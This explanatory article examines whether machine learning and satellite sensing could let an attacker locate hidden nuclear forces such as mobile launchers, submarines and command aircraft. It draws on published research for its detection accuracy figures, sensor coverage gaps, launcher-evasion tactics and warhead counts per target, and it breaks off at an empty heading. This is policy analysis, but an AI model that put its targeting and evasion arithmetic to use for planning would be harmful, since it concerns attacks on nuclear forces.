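# Could AI expose a nuclear-armed state's hidden forces and weaken its early warning?

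## How do nuclear-armed states keep the ability to retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and 4,012 were already with missile and aircraft units.

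In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, and courses such as Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still teach the distinction. Denial means persuading an adversary that an attack would fail or bring too many losses to be worth it, while punishment means threatening terrible harm afterwards. Deterrence between the large nuclear powers relies almost entirely on punishment, because no missile defence now in service could stop an attack by hundreds of warheads.

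A threat to retaliate is unlikely to deter an attacker who can first destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. US defence secretary Robert McNamara made "Counterforce/No Cities" official targeting doctrine in 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. A disarming strike, which some writers call a "splendid first strike", is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive such an attack, and survivability is the likelihood that a given weapon or command post still works afterwards. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who has written on whether AI could end mutual deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike would be suicidal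 as long as both rivals can be sure of a devastating second strike.

Opinions differ on how sure a nuclear-armed state must be that it can retaliate. The most optimistic view, as described in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), is that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. Others want a force whose survival is close to certain. The optimistic view deserves to be taken seriously because a single submarine can carry so many warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each Russian missile submarine can carry 16 missiles with four to six warheads apiece, or 64 to 96 warheads in total. By comparison, North Korea's entire arsenal is about 60 warheads.

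### Ways to survive an attack

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, names three strategies of survival: hardening, concealment and redundancy. Concealment covers two distinct practices, hiding forces and moving them. States with good sensors can also fire before an attack lands.

Nuclear-powered submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBNs) are both hidden and mobile. Britain has no other nuclear weapons and keeps at least one of its four SSBNs on patrol at all times. France has SSBNs too, along with about 50 aircraft that can deliver nuclear cruise missiles. The United States has 14, each with 20 missiles, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* puts eight to ten of them on patrol at any time. In a 2024 count of US forces, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues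 assigned roughly 970 of about 1,770 deployed warheads to submarines and 400 to land-based missiles.

The land equivalent is the mobile launcher, a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Russia depends on these more than on its silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers and 126 in silos, alongside 13 submarines. China has mobile launchers, tunnels to shelter them and six missile submarines. The United States has no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that the American public would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven past their homes.

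States with smaller arsenals combine these methods as far as money and technology allow. India has aircraft, land-based missiles and three submarines, and may have begun sending one of the submarines on occasional patrols with a few warheads aboard. Pakistan has land-based missiles and aircraft and is still testing its sea-based weapons. North Korea is building up its land-based missiles. Israel does not confirm that it has any nuclear weapons, so outsiders know least about how it protects them.

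Hardening means building something to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The usual example is the silo, a reinforced vertical shaft with a heavy lid and one missile inside. Silos used to be very safe from submarine-launched missiles, which were too inaccurate to hit them squarely. The Belfer Center brief estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If one warhead were aimed at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. With two warheads per silo, each hitting or missing independently, the survivors would number about 166 and 2. These are averages from unclassified estimates, and the result of a real attack would also depend on many other factors, such as how many missiles failed on the way. Still, the change is large enough that hardening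 alone no longer guarantees much protection.

A state can offset an attacker's accuracy by building more silos. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count about 350 new Chinese silos and list protection against a first strike as one of several likely motives for building them. The US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 of these silos. Kristensen and Korda's team saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but this does not prove that none took place. An attacker who could not tell which silos held missiles would have to target them all. Attacking 350 silos with two warheads each would take 700 warheads, about two fifths of the number the United States had deployed in 2024.

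The remaining method is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the missiles must be ready to launch within minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. They attribute the pressure to launch early partly to missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a leader who waits may have far fewer weapons left to use. Russia's published 2024 deterrence policy accordingly lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

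China may also be moving toward launch on warning. The US Defense Department sees signs of this in China's new silos, the fast-launching missiles meant for them and a growing set of early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues also describe an exercise in November 2021 in which a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a state that only wanted to disperse and fire quickly during a crisis would build and practise much the same things. Unlike the other methods, launch on warning requires leaders to decide within minutes, on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed that the attack is real.

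### The command system

A surviving missile is useless if its crew never receives an order. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that in the United States it consists of more than 150 separate systems.

The process begins with early warning. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight. Staff at command posts assess this information and present it to the leaders who can authorise a response. Some command posts are fixed, and the best protected of these are bunkers up to 700 metres underground. Others are on vehicles or aircraft. The curvature of the Earth limits how far away an enemy's radar can track the aircraft. Ground stations and satellites then transmit the leaders' order to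 submarines, silos, bombers and launchers.

States add back-ups in case an attack breaks this chain. It is thought that three people in Russia hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and that an order from President Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Kristensen and colleagues also describe a Russian missile regiment whose missiles appear to carry launch-code transmitters in place of warheads, so that the order could be sent even if ordinary communications had failed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system intended to trigger retaliation if the national leadership had been destroyed. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. An attacker who destroyed a government or cut off its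 communications therefore could not be sure of preventing retaliation.

### From detection to strike

To destroy a target whose position is secret, an attacker has to complete several steps in order. A mobile launcher makes a convenient example.

The attacker must first detect the launcher, which means a sensor registers an object. The attacker must then identify it, which means telling it apart from a fuel tanker, a timber lorry or an inflatable decoy. Next, the attacker must track it continuously, because one good photograph shows only where the launcher was when the satellite passed over. Continuous tracking means knowing where the vehicle is at every moment and not confusing it with another.

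The fourth step is to strike in time. Suppose that tracking stops when the missile is fired, the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink that area, but one warhead will not cover what remains. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a larger area takes more warheads. Finally, the attacker must find out whether the explosion destroyed a launcher or only hit a decoy or an empty stretch of road, while there is still time to fire again.

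AI is mostly relevant to the first three steps, detection, identification and tracking, because each involves finding a pattern in a large amount of data. The United States probably collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Looking 10 to 20 years ahead, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) consider in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that autonomous vehicles with sensors and machine-learning software, guided by constellations of small satellites, could in principle identify, track and target missile launchers. They add that the same kinds of technology could help the defender deceive an attacker and keep communications working.

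AI helps with the fourth step only indirectly. Better tracking reduces the area to bombard, and software can shorten planning, but a missile's flight time and its warhead's force depend on physics and engineering. Software may help assess damage from images if a sensor gets a clear view in the minutes after a nuclear explosion. For the command system, Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the most uncertain. Breaking into a system is a different problem from locating a vehicle or a boat.

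### Hidden targets and hard targets

How much a better search would help an attacker depends on why the target was safe to begin with.

| Target | Is its location secret? | What protects it | Would a better search help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-mobile launchers and command posts | The base is visible; the position in the field is secret | Movement, camouflage, decoys | Yes |
| Command aircraft | The airfield is visible; the position in flight is secret | Movement, distance from enemy radar | Yes |
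| Missile submarines | The port is visible; the position on patrol is secret | Quietness, the size and opacity of the ocean | Yes |
| Warning satellites and radars | No | Overlap between sensors, fear of the response | Hardly |
| Silos | No, though their contents may be | Concrete and steel, numbers, launch on warning | Hardly |
| Deep bunkers | Often not | Hundreds of metres of rock | Hardly |

Launchers, aircraft and submarines could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, so their survival depends on an attacker not knowing where they are. Any real advance in search directly threatens them. Deep bunkers are protected by being hard to destroy, so better search methods would not help an attacker who already has their coordinates. Winter-Levy says that bunkers 700 metres down would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

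Mobile forces are also hidden only while they are deployed. Submarines in port, launchers in their garages and aircraft on runways are in known locations, so a state can rely only on the forces that are out when an attack comes. The US Navy has eight to ten of its 14 ballistic missile submarines at sea, and Britain may have only one. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime and would need some notice to join them. Kristensen and colleagues think it would get that notice, because a nuclear attack on China would more likely follow weeks of tension or conventional war than come without warning.

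Silos are not hidden, and if the accuracy figures for 2017 are right, they are no longer hard enough to rely on and must depend on their numbers and on prompt launch. Launch on warning in turn depends on satellites and radars that are neither hidden nor hard. Fetter and Sankaran note that early warning has relied on a small number of satellites in high orbits, and that large constellations of cheaper ones in low orbit could make it less vulnerable. Until such constellations are in place, part of the protection is political. The conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 policy include any action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces.

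## What can machine learning add to a search for hidden military targets?

People have searched aerial and satellite photographs for military targets for decades, and most of what they look at is empty ground. Machine learning can do much of this searching. It is software that works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For image searches, the software is usually a neural network.

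### How a network learns to detect objects

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A neural network runs these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for each category it covers, such as 0.97 for "airliner". The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and at first the scores are useless. Engineers feed in images that people have labelled, measure how far each score is from the correct answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the early layers typically respond to edges and corners and the later ones to larger shapes such as wings, without anyone having to specify what those shapes look like.

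Finding an object in a large scene takes a further procedure. Pritt (2020), in *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*, used one of the simplest. The software cut each satellite image into overlapping windows, scored every window, kept those above a threshold, and deleted duplicate detections of the same object. Many newer detectors process the whole image in one pass, but they also produce scored boxes, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

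Detection probability, or recall, is the share of real targets that a detector reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly reports as targets. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. In a test on airliners, Pritt's detector found 76 of 79 and made 7 false reports, so its detection probability was 96 per cent and its precision 92 per cent. Lowering the threshold for reporting an airliner would catch more of them but also produce more false reports.

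### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Suppose a country has one million truck-sized vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and an attacker's sensors can see every vehicle. A detector that identifies 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 0.1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers would correctly report 95 launchers and wrongly report about 1,000 other vehicles. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 reports, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

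A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is a reasonable assumption. The network behind the airliner detector had about that rate when Pritt tested it on separate image clippings, mislabelling 3 of 2,821 harmless ones. Few of its reports were wrong, because the test had one airliner for every 24 harmless clippings. The imaginary country has one launcher for every 10,000 other vehicles, so the same rate would produce about ten false alarms per launcher. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even a 0.01 per cent error rate could produce about 100 false targets for every true one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. Precision therefore depends strongly on the amount of traffic as well as on the software.

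A second sensor can greatly improve precision. Suppose an imaging radar checks the 1,095 reported vehicles with the same error rates as the first sensor, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It would confirm 90 of the 95 launchers and only one of the 1,000 false alarms, raising precision from 9 to 99 per cent.

Real sensors are rarely so independent. A long, heavy tanker may look like a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image, because both show much the same size and shape. If the radar wrongly confirmed a fifth of the first sensor's false alarms, 200 would remain.

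| Rule for reporting a launcher | Launchers reported (of 100) | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both sensors agree, independent mistakes | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Both sensors agree, a fifth of mistakes shared | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent mistakes | Nearly 100 | 2,000 | 5% |

Requiring both sensors to agree also doubles the number of missed launchers, from 5 to 10. In a disarming strike, every missed launcher can fire back, so an attacker with warheads to spare might accept a report from either sensor despite the extra false alarms.

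### The search for air-defence sites in China

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) tried such a search on about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, which turned out to contain 16 sites. They had only 94 training images of Chinese sites outside that area, so they rotated, flipped and shifted copies until they had almost 900,000.

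The network scored 19.7 million overlapping image squares. After software grouped neighbouring detections, about 2,100 candidate locations remained, and the area left to check was about 660 times smaller. Four novices reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Three analysts with more experience took about 60 hours on average to search the same area by eye. The researchers calculated that the assisted search was 81 times faster, with about the same accuracy. That figure excludes about 13 hours of computing, although computing is cheap and more machines would shorten the time.

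Only 16 of the network's 2,100 candidates were real missile sites, a precision below 1 per cent, and people had the harder job of picking them out. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, tried to shorten the list. Their newer network was 99.4 per cent accurate on prepared test images. Over the same part of China, it produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites, so its precision was only 4.5 per cent. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the number of image squares searched. They estimate that a 99 per cent accurate detector would make 88,000 errors in searching 10,000 square kilometres.

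Cannaday and colleagues then trained further networks to detect launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles within each candidate. Combining the results cut the list to 55 candidates, 29 per cent of them real, without losing a site. A stricter combination produced 26 candidates, of which 15 were real, but it missed one site. An analyst can easily check 55 places, so for this purpose missing a site was probably worse than having the extra false alarms.

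Fixed sites like these are easier to find than mobile launchers. The ones in the 2017 study measured up to about 250 metres across, typically with four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, and few civilian places look like that. At one metre per pixel, such a site covers up to about 49,000 pixels, while a vehicle 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 60. A site also stays in place, so analysts can use old images and check it again later. The launch vehicles were much less dependable signs of a site because they move between sites or into nearby buildings, so Marcum and colleagues had to recognise sites by their layout. Curt Davis, who worked on both studies, cautioned in an article by Jeremy Hsu that small objects such as mobile launchers would be a much greater challenge because they cover fewer pixels.

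### How accurate are detectors on vehicles now?

The best-known early test was xView, a competition sponsored by two US defence agencies. It used about 1,000 satellite images, at 0.3 metres per pixel, with some 600,000 labelled objects in 60 categories, most of them vehicles, aircraft or vessels. According to Pritt, the winners scored no more than 30 per cent on mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a system finds objects, names them and draws boxes around them. In a separate contest on fixed facilities, winners approached 80 per cent accuracy, though they only had to name each facility, not find it.

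Part of the difficulty came from the xView dataset, which has over 210,000 small cars but only 17 objects labelled "railway vehicle", and whose labels are inconsistent. Pritt got much better results by concentrating on a few categories, with detection probabilities of 96 per cent for airliners and 95 per cent for excavators. At first, the excavator detector often flagged ground graders, which look similar. After Pritt trained it on graders as a separate category, its precision rose from 81 to 91 per cent. A network that covered all 60 categories correctly classified only 28 per cent of utility trucks and 21 per cent of engineering vehicles, even though it did not have to find them first.

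xView remains hard. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested a range of detectors on it, and the best reached 17.6 per cent average precision, even with a lenient rule for placing boxes. Results look very different when the task is only to sort objects into broad groups. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), a detector that had to tell only vehicles, aircraft and vessels apart, with very loose rules for placing boxes, got 77, 86 and 78 per cent of them right. Most of its errors were missed objects. Finding a vehicle is thus much easier than saying which of many kinds it is, and a search for launchers depends on the kind.

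The main recent advance is the geospatial foundation model, a large network that engineers train once on a huge and varied collection of images and then apply to many tasks. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which scored 85.5 per cent on a widely used detection test after further training on that test's own images. A related model scored about 30 per cent on two such tests when given only the names of the objects, and about 53 per cent when given 30 labelled examples of each category. A searcher with a few dozen good pictures of a launcher could therefore detect launchers much more accurately than one with only a description.

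Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LEVIRDet*, trained a detector on 2.56 million labelled objects and tried it on nine outside tests without further training. It averaged 80.6 per cent, against 75.5 for the best rival, even though the rivals had trained on each test's own images. When the boxes it drew around objects only had to be roughly in the right place, it scored above 98 per cent on some sets of aircraft but only 60 per cent on a set of small ships. The previous best on those ships was 48 per cent, so detection of small objects is improving but is still much less accurate than detection of large ones.

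Scores like these are a rough guide at best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers. In 252 cases, two or more papers reported results for what seemed to be the same model and test, and in 47 of these the results differed by at least five percentage points. The audit left out some leading detection tests because papers use one name for two different measures. Corley and colleagues also warn that scores on small image patches may not predict accuracy over a whole map. They asked for a shared testing tool, and *geo-eval-harness* (2026) offers one.

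In public tests, detectors are close to perfect at finding large, distinctive objects in clear, sharp images, but much weaker at finding small ones and telling similar vehicles apart. None of these tests measures false alarms across a whole country where the target is one vehicle in thousands. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and better-labelled examples of military vehicles, so their detectors may well be better than the public ones, but outsiders don't know by how much.

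### Combining sensors and watching for change

Machine learning can also combine evidence about the same place or object from different sources, such as photographs, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. This is called data fusion. A fusion network can learn how much weight to give each source, for instance relying more on radar on cloudy days. Published civilian work shows moderate gains. Bell and colleagues combined a model of landscapes with a model of human activity to predict 20 measures of natural-disaster risk across the United States, and the combination explained 11 per cent more of the variation, on average, than either model alone. However, predicting which districts are at risk of flooding is a very different task from tracking a single vehicle.

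Software can also learn what is normal at a place and report departures from it. For a military base, that might include how many vehicles stand outside, when they leave and which roads they use. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes Lockheed Martin software that searches wide areas and also monitors "watch boxes" around chosen sites. Fetter and Sankaran mention US military experiments with tools that look for patterns across many indicators, such as signs of troops gathering near a border. They also describe a US research effort to find signs of missile launch preparations in satellite images and other data. These methods could warn an attacker that launchers were about to leave their bases, but unusual activity often has an innocent explanation. If software watched 1,000 sites and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary days at each, it would raise about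 ten false alarms a day.

Using one sensor's report to decide where to point another, which specialists call "tipping and cueing", may be the most useful of these techniques. Suppose an intercepted signal correctly shows that five launchers are somewhere in a district with 1,000 truck-sized vehicles. The detector from the earlier example would find nearly all five and make about one false report, so its precision would be about 83 per cent instead of 9. Precision rises because there are far fewer harmless vehicles to confuse with launchers, even though the detector's error rates are the same. But a false or outdated signal would send the sharpest sensors to the wrong district.

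To support a disarming strike, all of these uses must provide answers in real time, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Thirteen hours of computing did not matter in a search for fixed concrete launch pads, but a mobile launcher could be hundreds of kilometres away by then.

### What machine learning cannot easily overcome

No algorithm can recover information that the sensor did not collect. Fetter and Sankaran describe how the company Planet uses more than 150 small satellites to photograph the whole Earth every day at 4 metres per pixel. A vehicle 20 metres by 3 would cover about four of those pixels, which is too few to tell a launcher from a lorry. Software can sharpen such an image, but the added detail is a guess based on other images. Planet also has satellites that photograph at 0.5 metres per pixel, but they can photograph a given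 target only about six times a day and collect no images of it between passes.

Training data is another weakness, because a network can fail badly on images unlike those it learned from. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, though its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. Fetter and Sankaran consider such false confidence especially dangerous in a crisis with a nuclear-armed state. Ordinary regional differences also matter. In the China study's tests, a network trained on 94 Chinese sites did better than one trained on more than 20 times as many sites from around the world.

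War would change the scene much more than a new camera angle does. Crews might use different roads, travel at other times, leave their usual escorts behind or mix with refugee traffic. An attacker could train a model on images of exercises, but no country has ever dispersed its launchers under nuclear attack, so no images of that exist. Even a small, accidental change can confuse software. In the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the tracking software of the US Patriot defence system. Engineers had to make 11 software changes to fix the problem. They had time to do so in a conventional war, but an attacker could not rely on such fixes in a disarming strike, which has to work the first time.

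A defender can also mislead a classifier on purpose. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that cause a network to mislabel it. Researchers have also done this with physical objects, such as stop signs altered to fool self-driving car software. Changes that fool one network often fool others with a different design, so a defender doesn't need to know exactly what software the attacker uses. Horowitz and colleagues also warn of "data poisoning", in which an adversary tampers with the training images so that the network learns to make errors.

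Proposed defences have a poor record. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 of them, although they found no single attack that worked against all of them. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that, for now, determined and technically advanced states can offset the threat that machine learning poses to their nuclear forces.

That conclusion is plausible but may be too optimistic. A defender who paints a pattern on a launcher cannot tell whether it worked, because the defender cannot see the attacker's results. A pattern that works against a camera may have no effect on radar, and the attacker may replace the network at any time. Realistic decoys are probably safer than tricks aimed at particular software, since they would also mislead human analysts.

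### Which limits would more capable AI ease?

More capable AI would help most with sorting and identification. In 2017 people had to review 2,100 candidates by hand. A more capable system could examine each one, compare it with older images, maps and radio intercepts, and do so continuously. Google's Earth AI already includes a software agent that breaks a question about a place into steps and passes each step to a suitable model. Better neural networks also need fewer labelled examples, which helps in identifying vehicles that outsiders seldom photograph.

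Any resulting fall in false alarms would be valuable. In the imaginary country, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false reports alongside the 95 true ones, and another tenfold cut would leave about 10. Cuts that large are conceivable where the images contain details that distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but without such details, improving the network would soon stop reducing false alarms.

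The benefits against surprise and deception are less certain. AI could write and test changes like the 11 made to Patriot's software much faster than engineers did in 1991, but someone would first have to observe how the targets had changed. It could also generate artificial training images of launchers in unfamiliar conditions, or learn to recognise common kinds of decoy. But the defender can use the same tools to test camouflage against many networks before relying on it. It is hard to say which side would gain more, and the answer may differ between pairs of countries.

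AI would still leave gaps in coverage. It could schedule satellites and aircraft to spend less time over empty ground, but seeing more of a country at once mostly requires more sensors. If 40 of 100 launchers are under cover or out of view in a given hour, even a perfect detector will find at most 60.

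## Could AI keep track of road-mobile launchers and command posts?

Once a launcher leaves its garage, an attacker has to find it and keep it in view until a warhead arrives. Much depends on how often sensors see the launcher, however good the software is.

Until now, aircraft have carried most of the military radars that watch the ground. The Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System, which the United States first deployed in 1991, could take radar pictures and follow vehicles across a whole region, and drones such as Global Hawk have carried similar radars. In May 2025, US defence officials still wanted both aircraft and satellites for this work (Albon and Losey, 2025, *Defense officials advocate for diverse target-tracking architecture*). But aircraft cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime, and air defences threaten them in war, so an attacker would have to rely mainly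 on satellites to watch launchers deep inside Russia or China.

### What each sensor misses

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land, and for much less in some places and seasons. Seeing many places at once is harder. They checked hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and all four were visible together for only 64 of the 8,760 hours in 2021. Infrared cameras can work in the dark, but heavy cloud blocks them too.

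Imaging radar sends out its own pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. A sharp radar picture would normally need an antenna far too large for a satellite, so the radar combines echoes from many points along its orbit to imitate one. The best small commercial radar satellites can distinguish details 0.25 metres across. At that resolution, a launcher 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide would cover about 720 pixels. But the radar has to keep its beam on one small area to achieve this. When it scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse, and the launcher would cover only about seven pixels.

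Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect. Echoes from an approaching vehicle return at a slightly higher frequency than echoes from the road, and those from a receding vehicle at a slightly lower one. Software removes every echo with the frequency expected from the ground, leaving only the moving vehicles. This is difficult from orbit because a satellite travels more than 1,000 times as fast as a lorry doing 20 kilometres an hour, so the lorry's motion adds very little to the frequency change caused by the satellite's own. But Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour.

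When a launcher stops, it disappears from moving-target radar because its echo now has the same frequency as the road's, and the software removes both. The operator can switch to imaging and look for a parked vehicle at the last known position. That works for one launcher on an empty road, but it is much harder for 100 launchers among thousands of lorries that also stop at junctions, fuel stations and depots.

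A radar satellite can also lose a moving launcher, because the radar measures only motion towards or away from the satellite. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied a proposed US system of 21 radar satellites and calculated that a launcher driving across the radar's line of sight at 20 kilometres an hour would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds, travelling 200 to 560 metres in that time. On an empty road, software could safely assume that the vehicle that reappears is the same one, but at a busy junction it might follow the wrong lorry from then on. Buildings and hills also block the view. Li estimated that a radar satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing a launcher driving close to a row of three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees.

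Satellites can also intercept radio signals. Several satellites together can locate a transmitter by triangulation, in any weather and without a picture of the vehicle. But this method can't detect a launcher that isn't transmitting.

| Sensor | Does it work at night and through cloud? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | No | Everything for about 70% of hours over land, and vehicles under cover |
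| Imaging radar | Yes | The rest of the country while it takes a detailed picture of one place, and vehicles under solid cover |
| Moving-target radar | Yes | Vehicles that stop or cross its line of sight |
| Radio interception | Yes | Vehicles that do not transmit |

AI could combine these sources. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar with optical images makes old methods of concealment less effective, because a crew now has to defeat several sensors at once. That is true on a clear day, but on a cloudy night the optical satellites contribute nothing, and if the crew also keeps radio silence, the attacker has only radar. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* concludes that radar satellites would have to be able to track a whole missile force by themselves, so defeating the radar would be enough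 to prevent tracking.

### Why short gaps in coverage matter

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. If satellites lose sight of it for that long and roads do not confine it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. Gaps like this would be common even with a good optical system. Planet hopes to photograph a given target up to 30 times a day, and if all 30 pictures came in 12 hours of daylight, they would be 24 minutes apart on average.

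After a gap, an attacker could probably find the launcher again if it were still on the road, because the circle would hold far fewer vehicles than the whole country and a detector would make few false reports. AI would help most at this stage. It could search the circle within minutes, compare each vehicle's size and shape with earlier images, and do the same for every other launcher at once.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew that knows them can hide while a satellite is overhead and drive to new cover when none is. After driving through three 24-minute gaps, the launcher could be anywhere within 48 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 7,200 square kilometres. The attacker could map where each launcher might be and lower the probability for every road that looked empty, but an empty road is weak evidence if the launcher uses roads only when no satellite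 is overhead. The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that earlier studies underrated this problem, and that a launcher would stay lost for as long as it could hide.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), Thomas MacDonald also criticizes existing research for tending to assume that crews operate their launchers badly. MacDonald, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at MIT, finds that simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to protect mobile missiles today.

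This argument is strongest when the gaps between satellite passes are long. The area to search grows with the square of the gap's length, so a five-minute gap would leave only about 35 square kilometres. The crew might also not find cover before the next satellite arrived. Satellites can adjust their orbits slightly too, which Li notes would make a crew's predictions less reliable. An attacker with enough satellites might therefore track launchers that an attacker with a few dozen would soon lose.

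### How many warheads would one launcher take?

A missile's flight time adds to the uncertainty. If the attacker fires at the end of the 24-minute gap without having found the launcher again, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher will have had 54 minutes to move. It could be up to 36 kilometres from its last known position, in a circle of about 4,100 square kilometres, five times the area after the gap alone.

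Fetter and Sankaran estimate that if the launcher could use only one road, an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads to bombard every place it might have reached. If the launcher could choose among several roads or drive off-road, the attacker would need at least several dozen.

In Li's figures, the number depends strongly on speed. Li assumed that a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes, and that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. The lower figures below assume China's average road density, and the higher ones apply where roads are so dense that the attacker must cover the whole area.

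| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed per launcher |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 to 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 to 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 to 80 |

By the same method and at the average road density, it would take about 24 warheads to cover the roads within reach after 24 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, and about 120 to cover those within reach after 54 minutes.

In 2007, the United States had enough warheads to cover China's long-range mobile missiles even if each launcher required 80. Li assumed that China would have only about 20 of these missiles, while the United States had 1,632 warheads of one type on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect a small force whose starting positions were known, and that China had to hide its launchers as well as move them.

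A larger force changes the result. Destroying Russia's 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles would take 2,376 warheads at a dozen each, but the United States had deployed only about 1,770 in 2024. Many of Russia's launchers, however, would probably be in their garages when an attack came, where one or two warheads would destroy them. The calculation also assumes that a launcher keeps driving during the attacking missile's flight, either because its crew is always on the move in a crisis or because someone warns the crew in time. One well-aimed warhead could destroy a launcher that was parked at a known spot and whose crew received no warning.

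The attacker could avoid most of this waste by sending the missile a new position in flight. US nuclear missiles cannot receive such updates. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not added a receiver because it fears that an enemy could interfere with it, or even divert a warhead. Warheads on today's ballistic missiles also cannot manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight. Cruise missiles can steer, but they would take hours to reach nuclear forces inside Russia or China. Better tracking would be much more useful with a new kind of missile, which an attacker would have to build and deploy in large numbers.

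### Could an attacker afford enough satellites?

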